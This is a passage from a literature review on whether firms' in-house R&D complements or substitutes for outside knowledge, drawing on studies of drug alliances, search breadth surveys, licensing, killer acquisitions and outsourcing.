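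Hess and Rothaermel split their sample at the average of 224 scientists. They found substitution within the same stage in both groups, but complementarity between stages only in the group with more scientists. A company may therefore need a certain amount of in-house expertise before it gains from combining stages.

Their explanation for complementarity is less convincing than the result. In the late-stage alliances they describe, the small partner has already discovered the drug and done the early development. It lacks the ability to run trials, deal with regulators and sell the product, and star scientists do not provide this. If the scientists do make such alliances more productive, it may be by judging which of the partner's drugs deserve a trial, which Arora and Gambardella would call the ability to evaluate.

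Evidence from Chinese electronics also suggests that whether in-house R&D complements outside knowledge depends on the kind of knowledge. *How to Benefit from Balancing External Knowledge Acquisition?* follows 77 listed electronics and information technology firms from 2004 to 2016 and distinguishes three routes: building on earlier patents (measured by citations), holding patents jointly with a partner, and buying patents. In-house R&D complemented the first and substituted for the other two. Earlier patents are public and cheap to consult, but a firm needs expertise to build on them, as Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies. Joint patents usually come from joint research, so they resemble the early-stage alliances for which Hess and Rothaermel found substitution.

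However, citations are an uncertain measure of what a firm has learnt, because patent examiners add some of them and the firm's engineers may never have read the cited patents. The result for joint patents also conflicts with Schmiedeberg's finding that cooperation and in-house research were complements in Germany. The Chinese study also found that in-house R&D complemented outside knowledge in firms that used the three routes about equally, but substituted for it in firms that relied mainly on one.

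Another study of electronics firms, by Tsai and Wang (2008), reached a more favourable conclusion about bought technology. According to Ceccagnoli and colleagues, it found that buying technology improved the performance of Taiwanese manufacturers only when combined with in-house R&D.

### When buying replaces in-house research

The Dutch study and the three studies of drug companies give different answers to the question of when buying replaces in-house research.

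| Study | External knowledge | Measure of results | Little in-house research | Much in-house research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokshin and colleagues | Contracted R&D | Productivity | Complements, but contracts add little | Complements, and contracts add more |
| Hagedoorn and Wang | Research alliances and acquisitions | Biotechnology patents | Substitutes | Complements |
| Ceccagnoli and colleagues | Licences | Drugs in development | Neither | Complements, if measured by publications and in one method only |
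| Hess and Rothaermel | Alliances | Patents and new drugs | Substitutes at the same stage | Substitutes at the same stage, complements across stages |

The first two studies both report that a firm needs enough research of its own, but they define the threshold differently. Lokshin and colleagues place it where contracts begin to raise productivity, while Hagedoorn and Wang place it where in-house research and external knowledge change from substitutes to complements. Lokshin and colleagues could not have found such a change, because their equation has a single interaction for all firms. The results therefore differ for firms with very little research. These firms gained nothing from outside knowledge in the Dutch estimates, but among drug companies they gained more than all but the very largest spenders.

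This may be because the firms bought different things. A Dutch manufacturer that contracts out a study receives a result that its own staff must apply. A drug company that acquires a biotechnology firm also gets its scientists, who can then produce patents without much help from their new colleagues. The firms also differ in size. The drug companies had 29,000 employees on average, and even one far below Hagedoorn and Wang's threshold would have spent more on research than most manufacturers, so that dollar threshold can't be applied to other industries.

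Hagedoorn and Wang studied the same industry as Hess and Rothaermel over an overlapping period, which makes their disagreement harder to explain. Both studies found that research alliances were substitutes for in-house research at most companies. For companies with the most research, Hagedoorn and Wang found complementarity, while Hess and Rothaermel still found substitution. Both could be right if substitution gives way to complementarity only at the companies with the very highest levels of research. Hess and Rothaermel's upper half begins at the average number of scientists, so it probably includes many companies below Hagedoorn and Wang's threshold, and these could outweigh the few above it. It is also possible that star scientists and research alliances are substitutes, and that the rest of the research budget, such as laboratories, trials and ordinary scientists, makes alliances more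 productive in the largest companies.

The results are more consistent for companies with strong research, which gained more from at least some kinds of outside knowledge. In the Dutch sample, they gained more from contracted R&D. In the drug industry, the largest spenders gained more from alliances, those that published most gained more from licences, and those with many scientists gained more from late-stage deals. But three of the four studies cover large drug companies in the 1980s, 1990s and early 2000s, and many of the same companies probably appear in all three. If Merck and Lilly had some unrecorded advantage in using outside knowledge, it could have influenced the results of all three studies.

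## Surveys of how widely and deeply firms search outside

Spending figures leave out much of the outside knowledge that firms use, because talking to customers, visiting trade fairs and reading journals cost little and seldom appear in a research budget. In *Open for Innovation*, Laursen and Salter (2006) counted such sources. They concluded that firms innovate more as they draw on more kinds of outside source, but only up to a point. They also concluded that outside search contributes less to innovation in firms that spend more on their own R&D, whereas the theory of absorptive capacity seems to imply that it should contribute more.

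### How British manufacturers search

Laursen and Salter used answers from 2,707 manufacturers to the 2001 UK Innovation Survey, the British part of the Community Innovation Survey. Managers rated how much their firm used each of 16 outside sources for innovation, as not at all, a little, moderately or a lot. Search breadth is the number of sources a firm used at all, and search depth is the number it used a lot. A firm that uses suppliers, customers and trade fairs, but uses only customers a lot, has a breadth of three and a depth of one. Breadth averaged 7.2 and depth 1.0.

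Suppliers (68% of firms), customers (66%) and health and safety standards (63%) were the most widely used sources. Only 27% of firms used universities, and 2% used them a lot. Breadth is the number of kinds of source a firm uses, so working closely with ten universities adds no more to it than contacting one university once.

Laursen and Salter measured results by the share of sales from products that were new to the world, new to the firm or significantly improved. Only 400 firms had any sales of products new to the world. They therefore used a Tobit model, and took logarithms because a few firms had very high shares. In simplified form, their equation is

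*y* = *bB* + *cB*² + other factors

where *B* is breadth and *y* is the logarithm of one plus the percentage share. Depth has two similar terms. The other factors include R&D spending, size and industry. The effect of one more source is approximately *b* + 2*cB*, which is zero when *B* = −*b*/2*c*. If *b* is positive and *c* negative, the curve rises to that point and then falls. For products new to the world, breadth has a turning point at 0.549/(2 × 0.024) = 11.4 sources.

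| Products | Breadth: *b*, *c* | Turning point | Depth: *b*, *c* | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New to the world | 0.549, −0.024 | 11.4 | 0.370, −0.057 | 3.2 |
| New to the firm | 0.617, −0.027 | 11.4 | 0.203, −0.031 | 3.3 |
| Significantly improved | 0.795, −0.033 | 12.0 | −0.029, −0.015 | None |

Breadth of search matters more for improved products, and depth for products new to the world. Laursen and Salter had expected this. When a technology is new, only a few users, suppliers or universities understand it, so a firm has to work closely with them. Once the technology matures, useful knowledge is spread among many more organisations.

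### Does too much search make results worse?

Laursen and Salter do not report how many firms used more than 11 sources. The average number of sources was 7.2 and the standard deviation was 5.3, so the share was probably between 20% and 30%, which puts the turning point for breadth well within the data. However, a curve with a squared term can turn down even if results rise quickly and then level off, because a parabola that follows the early rise has to fall later.

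Laursen and Salter acknowledge that a significant squared term shows only that returns diminish. To find out whether returns become negative, they grouped firms by number of sources and estimated each group's results separately. The table compares these estimates with the average values that the parabola implies for the same groups. All figures are for products new to the world and give the difference from firms with 9–14 sources on the logarithmic scale.

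| Number of sources | Parabola | Separate estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 | −3.8 | 0.6 |
| 1–4 | −1.9 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5–8 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 9–14 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 15–16 | −0.3 | +0.2 | 0.3 |

The firms with the most sources did no worse than those with 9–14. Most of the gain comes from having any sources at all, and the estimates are nearly flat beyond the first few. The sample also includes firms that were not innovating, which had little reason to report sources of information for innovation, so the large initial gain may mostly reflect the difference between firms that try to innovate and firms that do not.

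There is slight evidence that performance falls at high levels of depth. Firms that used 9–16 sources heavily did worse than those that used 2–4 heavily, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level. The mean and standard deviation of depth imply that at most 4% of firms, or about 113, used 9–16 sources heavily, and the true number was probably much smaller. The turning point also depends on how depth is defined. It is three sources if only heavy use counts, between six and seven if moderate use also counts, and about six out of eight if depth means the number of types of formal partner.

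Later researchers often cite the fall as an established result. *Learning from openness*, for example, attributes to Laursen and Salter the finding that returns to breadth become negative beyond some limit, although their own comparison of groups found no such fall for breadth. It also objects that analysing a survey taken at one time means assuming that outside links have only an immediate effect, whereas firms may need years to learn how to manage them. Poor results could also cause broad search rather than result from it, because a firm whose project is going badly may consult more people.

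Other samples have produced similar curves. Vahter (2014), in *Openness and innovation performance*, used five surveys of Irish manufacturing plants from 1994 to 2008 and found an inverted U in the number of kinds of innovation partner, for both smaller and larger plants. *The double-edged sword of external search in collaboration networks* reports an inverted U for both breadth and depth, using patents from a single industry. *User–producer interaction as a driver of innovation* (2011) found that, among 3,418 Danish firms, relying on customers beyond a certain point was associated with lower sales of innovative products. These results make it unlikely that the curve is unique to Britain, but the same objection applies wherever the evidence for a fall is a squared term.

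Formal checks are less common. The replication database FORRT lists one replication of *Innovation objectives, knowledge sources, and the benefits of breadth*, a well-known Finnish study by Aija Leiponen and Constance Helfat. FORRT classes the outcome as mixed, although the replicators said they had largely confirmed the core findings. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are of limited help here because they usually combine correlations, which measure straight-line relationships and so cannot locate a turning point. One that pooled 171 studies, *A meta-analysis of the impact of open innovation on performance* (Nguyen, Huang and Tian, 2021), found that the effect of openness depends on how a study measures performance.

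### Why over-search might happen

Laursen and Salter call excessive search "over-search", a term they take from research on patents by Riitta Katila and Gautam Ahuja. They draw on a 1997 model by Kenneth Koput to explain its causes. A firm may receive more ideas than its staff can assess, so it chooses badly or not at all. Ideas may also arrive at the wrong time or in the wrong part of the firm, as when a supplier proposes a better material after the engineers have fixed the design. Managers who consider too many ideas may give none of them the time and money it needs.

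These explanations differ in how much in-house research would help. If the difficulty is assessing ideas, a firm with more scientists should be able to use more sources before its results suffer. More scientists would help much less if the difficulty is managers' limited attention, and might make it worse, because managers would have to consider the scientists' ideas too. Laursen and Salter did not measure any of the three causes directly.

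### Too much contracted research

Grimpe and Kaiser (2010), in *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition*, looked for a similar limit in contracted R&D by relating spending on it, as a share of sales, to the share of sales from products new to the market. They used 4,564 observations of 3,966 German manufacturing and service firms with product innovations, from surveys in 2001, 2005 and 2009. About a third of the observations involved some contracted R&D, averaging 2% of sales.

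Grimpe and Kaiser expected heavy R&D outsourcing to hurt firms for three reasons. Competitors can hire the same contractor, so what a firm buys may not give it an advantage over them. A firm that does less research loses practice in adapting outside results to its own products. Contractors also take up managers' time. Grimpe and Kaiser expected in-house R&D to counteract all three problems, so that a firm could outsource more before further outsourcing began to hurt it.

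Their squared term was negative and highly significant, and the interaction between in-house and contracted R&D was positive. For firms with no in-house R&D, the curve peaked when contracted R&D reached 87% of sales. The peak rose to 90% for firms at the 95th percentile of in-house R&D and 96% for those at the 99th. In a separate estimate, the peak rose from 64% for firms with no partners to 95% for firms with three kinds of partner.

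Hardly any firm spends that much. Among firms that contracted out R&D, spending on it was below 38% of sales in 99% of observations. Grimpe and Kaiser infer that most firms sensibly stop before outsourcing does harm. It is at least as likely that the data cannot show whether it ever does. Fewer than about 15 observations lie above 38%, and these may well be young companies with low sales, so the peak results mostly from fitting a parabola. In the estimate without an interaction term, the peak is at 1.090/(2 × 0.471), or 116% of sales.

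The positive interaction supports complementarity and does not depend on the peak, but it is small. For a firm with no in-house R&D, the coefficient on the first bit of contracted R&D is 0.985. For a firm whose in-house R&D is 8.3% of sales, the average among firms that contract out, the coefficient rises by 0.145 × 0.083 = 0.012, or about 1%. The three surveys also allow little control for hidden differences between firms. At least 85% of the firms appear only once, so the researchers could not track changes within those firms and had to rely on random effects.

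*Towards an open R&D system* (Berchicci, 2013) uses the external share of a firm's R&D, a measure on which a turning point is much easier to reach. Among Italian manufacturers, innovation results improved as the external share rose to a threshold, then declined beyond it. The decline was larger for firms with greater R&D capacity. Berchicci's (2014) summary for managers, *Why external R&D collaboration is not always good for business*, describes data on roughly 2,500 research-intensive firms from surveys in 2001 and 2004. He puts the best external share at about a third for firms that know little about a subject and at 23% for those that know more.

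Berchicci calls this a substitution effect, but an inverted U in the external share says little about whether the two kinds of research are complements. When the total is fixed, a larger external share means less in-house research. Suppose results are

*a*√*I* + *e*√*E*

where *I* is in-house R&D, *E* is external R&D, and *a* and *e* measure how productive each is. The two contributions merely add up, so there is no interaction. Results are nevertheless best when the external share is *e*²/(*a*² + *e*²), and fall on either side of it. If *a* and *e* are equal, the best share is half.

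The difference between strong and weak firms can also arise without substitution. In this example, if in-house research becomes about 30% more productive, the best share of R&D to buy outside falls from a third to 23%, even though outside research is as useful as before. A firm with a larger budget may also buy more outside research in total while buying a smaller share. For example, a firm that spends €10 million on R&D and buys a third of it outside buys €3.3 million of outside research, while a firm that spends €20 million and buys 23% outside buys €4.6 million.

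### Why R&D might weaken the gain from search

In Britain, the gain from search clearly falls as R&D rises. R&D intensity (R&D spending as a percentage of sales) had negative interactions with both breadth and depth for all three kinds of product, although Laursen and Salter had predicted that it would increase the gain from both. For products new to the world, the interaction coefficients were −0.016 for breadth and −0.015 for depth. The estimates imply that the turning point for breadth is 11.7 sources for a firm with no R&D and 9.9 for one that spends 5% of its sales on R&D.

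| Study | Outside knowledge | Turning point, little in-house R&D | Turning point, much in-house R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laursen and Salter | Kinds of source used | 11.7 | 9.9 |
| Grimpe and Kaiser | Contracted R&D as a share of sales | 87% | 96% |
| Berchicci | External share of R&D | About 33% | 23% |

The British result is weaker than it looks. Laursen and Salter used one-sided tests, which are appropriate only for an effect in the predicted direction, and these effects went the other way. In a two-sided test, the interaction with breadth is borderline significant at the 5% level, and the one with depth only at the 10% level. They also left out a squared R&D term, which Lokshin and colleagues showed can create a spurious negative interaction. R&D intensity and breadth were only weakly correlated (0.10), so the distortion is probably small, unless the few firms with very high R&D had a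 large influence.

The logarithmic scale matters too. At average values, one more source raises *y* by about 0.20, and one more percentage point of R&D intensity raises it by about 0.17. For a firm that already sells products new to the world, the interaction in percentage points of sales has the same sign as

0.20 × 0.17 − 0.016 ≈ 0.02

which is positive. Research and breadth are then mild complements for firms with up to eight sources and substitutes for firms with more. Laursen and Salter report that their main results kept their signs and significance without the logarithms, so the scale may be only part of the explanation.

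Another possibility is that informal search works differently from purchased research. A firm hardly needs a laboratory to follow safety standards or visit a trade fair, so there is little reason to expect complementarity under Cohen and Levinthal's theory. A research contract is harder to specify and apply, and Grimpe and Kaiser found a positive interaction for contracts. But Vega-Jurado and colleagues found that acquiring knowledge from scientific organisations mattered less to Spanish manufacturers with strong in-house R&D, although under the theory a firm's own research should help most with this kind of knowledge. The British count cannot resolve the question, because it gives a university the same weight as a trade fair.

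The most convincing explanation is that firms with strong research have less to learn. Berchicci compares them with a top student, who gains little from studying with weaker ones. In *Research versus development*, Lopes-Bento found a related pattern among Spanish firms followed over time. Their gains from external knowledge shrank as research, as opposed to development, made up more of their in-house R&D. This is compatible with the theory of absorptive capacity, because a strong laboratory may absorb more of what it finds outside and still gain less if it already knows much of it or has its own alternative. Sales of new products reflect only the net effect. Berchicci adds that a sophisticated laboratory is better at judging partners and so needs fewer of them, much as Arora and Gambardella argued about drug companies.

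Laursen and Salter prefer another explanation, the "not invented here" syndrome, in which a firm's technical staff resist outside ideas. They also suggest that in-house ideas compete with outside ones for managers' attention. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey had no questions about either. A firm whose staff rejected good outside ideas would look the same in these data as one whose staff already had better ideas.

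R&D spending may be a poor measure of the ability to absorb knowledge. Denicolai, Ramirez and Tidd argue in *Overcoming the false dichotomy between internal R&D and external knowledge acquisition* that such spending can also constrain what a firm absorbs, now and later. A firm may spend heavily on a narrow technology and have nobody who can judge developments in other fields. Despite its high R&D intensity, it would have limited ability to use most of the 16 sources in the British survey.

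## Drug company deals and the acquirer's own research

Drug development records show what happens to a project after a firm buys it, which surveys and spending records do not. Regulators require companies to test every new drug in the same order, and commercial databases note when each project starts, stops or changes owner. Researchers can therefore compare drugs that a company bought with drugs that it or others discovered and kept. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, used such records to follow more than 16,000 drug projects from more than 4,000 companies, including projects that one company started and another took over.

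### What a buyer can learn before a deal

| Stage | What the company tests | Projects that complete the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | The compound's properties, in the laboratory and in animals | Few |
| Phase 1 | Safety, usually in healthy people | 88.2% |
| Phase 2 | Effectiveness, in a small group of patients | 72.5% |
| Phase 3 | Effectiveness, in a large group of patients | 61.2% |

The percentages come from *Productivity in pharmaceutical–biotechnology R&D* (Danzon, Nicholson and Pereira, 2005), which covers 1,910 compounds that more than 900 firms developed in the United States between 1988 and 2000. Multiplying the percentages gives a 39% success rate for projects that enter human trials, whereas the usual estimate for new compounds is about 20%. Danzon and colleagues count each disease for which a company tests a drug as a separate project, and companies tend to test their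 most promising drugs against more diseases.

A company can buy a drug at any of these stages. Before phase 1 it has only laboratory and animal data, and hardly anyone can tell which compounds will succeed. After phase 2 it can examine results from patients, but the price is higher. According to *Lemons, or Squeezed for Resources?* (Neuberger, Oraiopoulos and Drakeman, 2017), buyers often repeat critical experiments in another laboratory, have scientists review the seller's notebooks, and have health professionals analyse individual patients' records. The seller has to collect much of this information for the regulator anyway. A buyer could hire consultants for some of the checks, but it needs people who can decide which experiments are critical.

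Even a well-informed buyer can be unlucky. In 2008 the Danish company Lundbeck, a specialist in diseases of the nervous system, paid Myriad Genetics US$100 million for the European rights to Flurizan, an Alzheimer's drug that had completed phase 2. Six weeks later the drug failed in phase 3. Genentech did far better with Rituxan, a cancer antibody that it licensed from Idec in 1995, also after phase 2. It committed less than US$60 million, and the drug had worldwide sales of about US$5 billion by 2008. Neither case shows how much the buyer's own research contributed, since both companies knew their field well.

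### Buying to fill a gap

Large drug companies often buy others when their own research has produced too little. In *Mergers and Acquisitions in the Pharmaceutical and Biotech Industries*, Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson (2004) studied 383 firms from 1988 to 2001. They found that large firms merged in response to expiring patents and gaps in the drugs they had in development, while small firms mostly merged because they were in financial trouble. Pfizer's more recent purchase of Metsera, an obesity drug developer, fits the pattern for large firms. According to TechTarget's *Mergers and acquisitions in pharma and biotech*, Pfizer won a bidding war for Metsera in November 2025 with an offer of US$10 billion. It had given up its own obesity pill, danuglipron, earlier that year.

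In *The outsourcing of R&D through acquisitions in the pharmaceutical industry*, Higgins and Rodriguez (2006) examined 160 acquisitions from 1994 to 2001. They built a "desperation index" from the state of a company's pipeline and how much protection its existing drugs had left. More desperate companies were more likely to make an acquisition to replenish their research. On average, acquirers' share prices rose by more than the market's movement would explain when they announced the deals. The gains were larger for acquirers that already had access to information about the target's research, for example from an earlier alliance.

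A company that buys because its laboratories have failed is using outside research as a substitute for its own, much like the electronics firms that spent less on R&D and bought more companies. But a buyer that understands the target's research seems to gain more from the deal, which is consistent with in-house knowledge making purchases more valuable. This is only indirect evidence that in-house research helps, because a company with little research of its own can still learn about a target through an alliance. Share prices also reflect what investors expect from a deal, not whether it produces any drugs.

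### Are licensed drugs lemons?

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show how hidden defects can spoil a market. Sellers know which cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer only the price of an average car. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average quality further. A biotechnology company may likewise know more about its compounds than any buyer, license out the weak ones and keep the best. If so, a drug company that relied on licences would get the compounds that biotechnology companies did not want to keep.

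Gary Pisano tested this idea in *R&D Performance, Collaborative Arrangements and the Market for Know-How* (1997). Using data on 260 biotechnology projects, he found that projects developed with partners did worse than those that companies developed alone, and concluded that there was a lemons problem.

Danzon and colleagues found nearly the opposite with their larger and later sample. They estimated the probability that a project would complete each phase, adjusting for the type of disease, the company's experience and several other factors. Projects with a partner were about as likely as others to succeed in phase 1, but their success rate was 9 percentage points higher in phase 2 and 14 points higher in phase 3. They also looked separately at companies with 3 or fewer drugs in development (small), 4 to 24 (medium-sized) and 25 or more (large). The table gives differences from the average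 success rate, in percentage points.

| Discovered by | Developed with | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small company | No partner | +3.9 | −0.2 | +2.2 |
| Small company | Medium-sized company | −9.2 | +17 | +8.6 |
| Small company | Large company | −1.6 | +13 | +7.1 |
| Medium-sized company | No partner | +3.6 | −3.1 | +0.9 |
| Medium-sized company | Large company | −1.2 | +12 | +15 |
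| Large company | No partner | −3.0 | +1.0 | −0.7 |
| Large company | Any partner | +2.9 | +2.2 | +11 |

The only sign of lemons is the estimate of −9.2 (standard error 4.8) for drugs that small companies licensed to medium-sized ones before the end of phase 1. Danzon and colleagues suggest that large companies have enough experience to avoid such drugs. This would agree with Arora and Gambardella's argument about the ability to evaluate, but the evidence is thin. The estimate for large partners is −1.6 (standard error 4.0), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

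The advantage of partners in later phases might also come from evaluation, if experienced companies pick better drugs, or from use, if they run better trials. Danzon and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate the two. In phase 3, projects from companies that had worked on 30 phase 3 drugs succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 51% for companies that had worked on one. This suggests skill in running trials matters, although the effect of experience became statistically insignificant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences among the 22 largest companies.

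### When the deal is signed

The comparison also depends on when a partner joins. Danzon and colleagues counted a project as an alliance if the companies signed at any time before the end of the phase. Suppose 100 drugs enter phase 3, of which 60 will succeed. Halfway through, 20 have already failed. Partners then pick 40 of the remaining 80 at random and contribute nothing to their development. Of those 40, 30 succeed, a rate of 75%. The 60 drugs without a partner include the 20 early failures, so only 30 of them succeed, a rate of 50%. The drugs with partners appear to do 25 percentage points better because the early failures are all counted in the other group.

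Arora, Gambardella and colleagues (2009) raise this objection in *A Breath of Fresh Air?* and point out that drug companies often sign marketing agreements for drugs that are already doing well. They therefore counted only licences signed before phase 1. Their sample consists of 3,311 American projects that entered preclinical testing between 1980 and 1994, and they left out projects that companies developed jointly.

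They also dealt with a less obvious form of selection. A company sends a compound into trials only if its chance of success times its value if approved exceeds the cost of the trials, or

*p* × *V* > *D*

where *p* is the probability of success, *V* the value of an approved drug and *D* the cost of the trials. If a drug would be worth US$1 billion and the trials cost US$120 million, the company needs a chance above 12%, which happens to be the average threshold that they estimated. A company with a higher threshold tests fewer compounds and sees more of them succeed, even if its scientists are no better. A licence may itself change the threshold, because a buyer that pays all the costs and shares the revenue needs a better chance of success to break even.

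To separate the threshold from the quality of the compounds, Arora and colleagues assumed that market size, the number of competitors and whether a company is publicly traded affect which compounds enter trials but not whether those compounds work. The logic is much the same as that of the exclusion test for complementarity. The assumption is reasonable for biology but less so for business decisions, since a company may stop a trial because a rival has just launched a similar drug.

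Licensed compounds had slightly higher odds of success than those developed in-house, with a difference of 0.08 in log-odds and a standard error of 0.42. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about half the odds of in-house compounds to about two and a half times those odds. Only 8% of the projects involved a licence. The estimate does not support a lemons problem, but it cannot rule out a fairly serious one.

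Some earlier studies compared licensed drugs with the buyer's own discoveries. Arora and colleagues consider this the wrong test for a lemons problem, which exists only if sellers license out worse compounds than they keep. They estimate that biotechnology companies, particularly those founded from 1988 onwards, had weaker compounds on average than established drug companies. A licensed compound may therefore fail more often than the buyer's own even if the seller did not keep its better compounds for itself. This might explain why a 2005 study by Ilan Guedj found that projects financed by drug companies but developed by biotechnology companies were more likely to fail.

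Neuberger and colleagues instead compared licensed and in-house drugs at the same stage of development. They studied 170 biotechnology companies between 1980 and 2012 and included only licences between biotechnology companies. They counted each drug once because they thought that Pisano, like Arora and colleagues, had been wrong to treat each disease as a separate product. Of the 48 drugs licensed in phase 1, 23% reached the market, compared with 21% of the 634 in-house drugs that entered phase 1. For phase 2, the figures were 29% of 52 licensed drugs and 30% of 439 in-house drugs. They concluded that the lemons problem does not exist in practice.

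That conclusion is too strong for samples of about 50. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 10 percentage points worse to 14 better for drugs licensed in phase 1, and from about 14 worse to 12 better for phase 2. A success rate of 11% instead of 21% would be a large discount in quality, and these data barely rule it out. Still, the two studies with the most careful treatment of timing both found almost no difference, and neither reproduced the pattern in Pisano's older, smaller sample.

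Even if licensed drugs succeed as often as the drugs sellers keep, buyers may still need their own scientists to screen out weak ones. Suppose biotechnology companies keep drugs with a 30% chance of success, while half the drugs they offer have a 30% chance and half have a 10% chance. If the buyers' scientists reject the weaker half, the licensed drugs succeed as often as the ones the sellers kept. A researcher would then find no lemons among the licensed drugs, although the sellers had tried to pass some on. Neuberger and colleagues attribute the equal success rates partly to the checks that buyers make, and Arora and colleagues note that drug licensees usually do their own research, so they can judge what they are offered.

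Sellers also have reasons to part with good compounds. A small company may license its best drug because it cannot pay for phase 3, and Danzon and colleagues mention that a large company may have more drugs ready for trials than staff to run them. If the contract makes much of the payment depend on the drug passing later trials, a seller also gains less from getting rid of one it expects to fail.

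### Acquisitions that end projects

An acquirer that already works in the same field should be the best judge of what it buys, but it may also have the strongest reason to shut it down. In the early 2000s, the American company Questcor had a monopoly on a type of hormone drug with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other conditions. In 2013 it bought the American rights to Synacthen, a synthetic competitor, and did not develop it. The Federal Trade Commission later argued that Questcor had bought the rights to protect its monopoly.

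Cunningham and colleagues use the term "killer acquisitions" for deals in which a company buys a start-up and ends a project that would have competed with its own product. Such deals can be profitable. Suppose a start-up needs to spend 40 to finish a drug that would earn it 60. On its own, it would finish the drug and gain 20. An established company earns 100 from a similar drug, but would earn only 50 if the start-up's drug reached the market. If the company owned both drugs, it would earn 130, so spending 40 to finish the new one would add only 30 to its earnings. If it bought the start-up and ended the project, it would keep earning 100 instead of 50. It could therefore pay up to 50 for the start-up, which would accept anything above 20.

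Cunningham and colleagues counted a project as overlapping if the acquirer had a drug or project that treated the same kind of disease by the same mechanism. After an acquisition, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in a given year than projects bought by companies without an overlap. Before the acquisition, both kinds developed at similar rates. The result held when the researchers compared each project with its own earlier record. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in their sample, or about 46 to 63 a year, were killer acquisitions.

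The evidence counts against three more innocent reasons for ending an overlapping project. An acquirer with several projects may keep only the most promising, but the result also held when the target had a single drug. An acquirer may instead want the target's technology or staff, but Cunningham and colleagues found no sign that acquirers used the technology in later projects. Only 22% of the targets' inventors ever went to work for the acquirer, and those who did became no more productive. Overlapping projects also had not been in decline before the sale, as they would have been if acquirers were salvaging failed companies.

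Two further explanations are harder to dismiss. An acquirer that knows the mechanism well may recognise sooner that a drug will fail, especially once it sees all the seller's data. It may also have a better project of its own. Comparing single-drug targets does not exclude this, because the second project belongs to the acquirer. Arora and colleagues describe companies taking several compounds for one disease into trials and then marketing at most one.

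The strongest argument that many of these closures protected existing profits is that they were concentrated in markets with few competing drugs, and in cases where the acquirer's own patent still had a long time to run. A company with better scientific judgement would presumably stop a weak project regardless of when its own patents expired. Acquisitions of overlapping targets also clustered just below the value at which companies must notify the authorities of a deal. The evidence on competition is less clear than the evidence on notification. In Cunningham and colleagues' slides, overlap lowered a project's yearly chance of continuing by about 2 percentage points where there was little competition. Where there was more competition, the effect was statistically insignificant, but the estimate was so imprecise that in one of the two versions the difference between the markets could easily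 be due to chance.

In these acquisitions, the purchased drug would compete with the acquirer's own in the market for finished drugs, as with the second cholesterol compound. The company may gain nothing from developing it, even if its scientists understand it very well. In a study that counts only approved drugs, this looks the same as a failure to absorb outside knowledge.

Economists disagree about how acquisitions affect innovation overall. *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation* (2025), from the consultancy Cornerstone Research, reports a large positive association between deals and new drug launches. This association may arise partly because acquirers choose targets whose drugs are close to launch. The study also cites research by Chiara Fumagalli and others, who argue that an acquirer can finish projects that the target could not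 afford. None of this refutes Cunningham and colleagues, who consider most acquisitions in their sample ordinary and call the overall welfare effect ambiguous. The prospect of a sale may also encourage people to start drug companies.

### Research after large mergers

A merger between two large drug companies combines two existing research operations. Carmine Ornaghi's 2009 study, which Cunningham and colleagues cite as evidence that mergers reduce innovation, found that merged drug companies performed worse than others. Companies with more closely related technology did no better from merging. This counts against a simple version of absorptive capacity, in which a company gains most from knowledge close to its own, but it would make sense if much of the combined research was duplicated.

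Companies that merge may have been heading for trouble anyway, so Danzon, Epstein and Nicholson estimated each firm's probability of merging from its recorded characteristics and compared merged firms with others that had been about as likely to merge. Large merged firms had similar changes in R&D spending to the comparison firms, but slower growth in operating profit. Weakness before the merger therefore explains some of the poor results after it. Danzon also told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that there was no evidence that bigger R&D departments were more productive, and little evidence that breaking them into small units helped.

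### Search and development

This evidence gives some support to the consultants' "search and development" proposal, under which drug companies would license all their compounds. Licensed drugs do not seem to be clearly worse than others. In Danzon and colleagues' estimates, the experience that mattered was in late trials, which such a company would still run, while experience in the same disease area made no measurable difference. Billette de Villemeur, Scannell and Versaevel note that outsourcing also turns fixed costs into variable ones and gives a company quick access to many new technologies.

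According to Arora and colleagues, established drug companies' own compounds were more likely to succeed than those of biotechnology companies, even allowing for the size and range of their research. They estimated success rates of 27% for established companies, 19% for older biotechnology companies and 7% for younger ones. Some of the gap may exist because young companies take on riskier projects, which would be worth more if they worked. Even so, an established company that closed its laboratories would lose a comparatively good source of drugs and would need low licence prices to make up for it.

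No drug company in these studies provides a clean test of complementarity, because nearly all the buyers did their own research. GlaxoSmithKline aimed to spend half its R&D budget externally, which would have left it with a large research organisation. The company, now called GSK, still runs its own discovery laboratories.

People who favour search and development often point out that a large share of drugs comes from outside. The 22 largest companies in Danzon and colleagues' sample had discovered 416 of their phase 3 projects and licensed 170 from smaller companies, so roughly 29% came from smaller companies. The dependence has probably grown since 2000, and Neuberger and colleagues describe 2015 as a record year for large companies' investment in outside innovation. Large companies were also important suppliers. Of the phase 3 projects they had discovered, they shared just over half with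 a partner, sometimes a smaller one.

The share of drugs that come from outside, however high, measures where drugs were discovered, not what the buyer did to find them and finish developing them. If a company's chemists examine ten compounds, reject nine and license one that wins approval, the statistics count that drug as entirely external, just as they would if the company had picked it at random. Testing whether the chemists were needed would require knowing how the nine rejected compounds turned out and how often companies without chemists choose well.

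## Case studies of firms that outsourced and lost technical competence

Some manufacturers stopped designing whole parts of their products and left that work to suppliers. At least one later found that its own engineers could no longer specify or judge the work, a loss that management researchers call "hollowing out". The records of drug companies that bought compounds do not show what happens when a firm stops doing a kind of technical work, because nearly all of these companies kept their own laboratories.

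### How buying can erode the ability to buy

In theory, a firm loses technical competence after it pays a supplier to do something its own staff used to do, such as designing a dashboard. Some of the staff leave, and the rest stop practising the task. After a few product generations, nobody in the firm can write a precise specification or tell whether the supplier's design and price are reasonable. The supplier gains bargaining power because the firm cannot check its claims or easily do without it. Rebuilding the skill is slow because the firm has to hire specialists, who then need time to learn its products.

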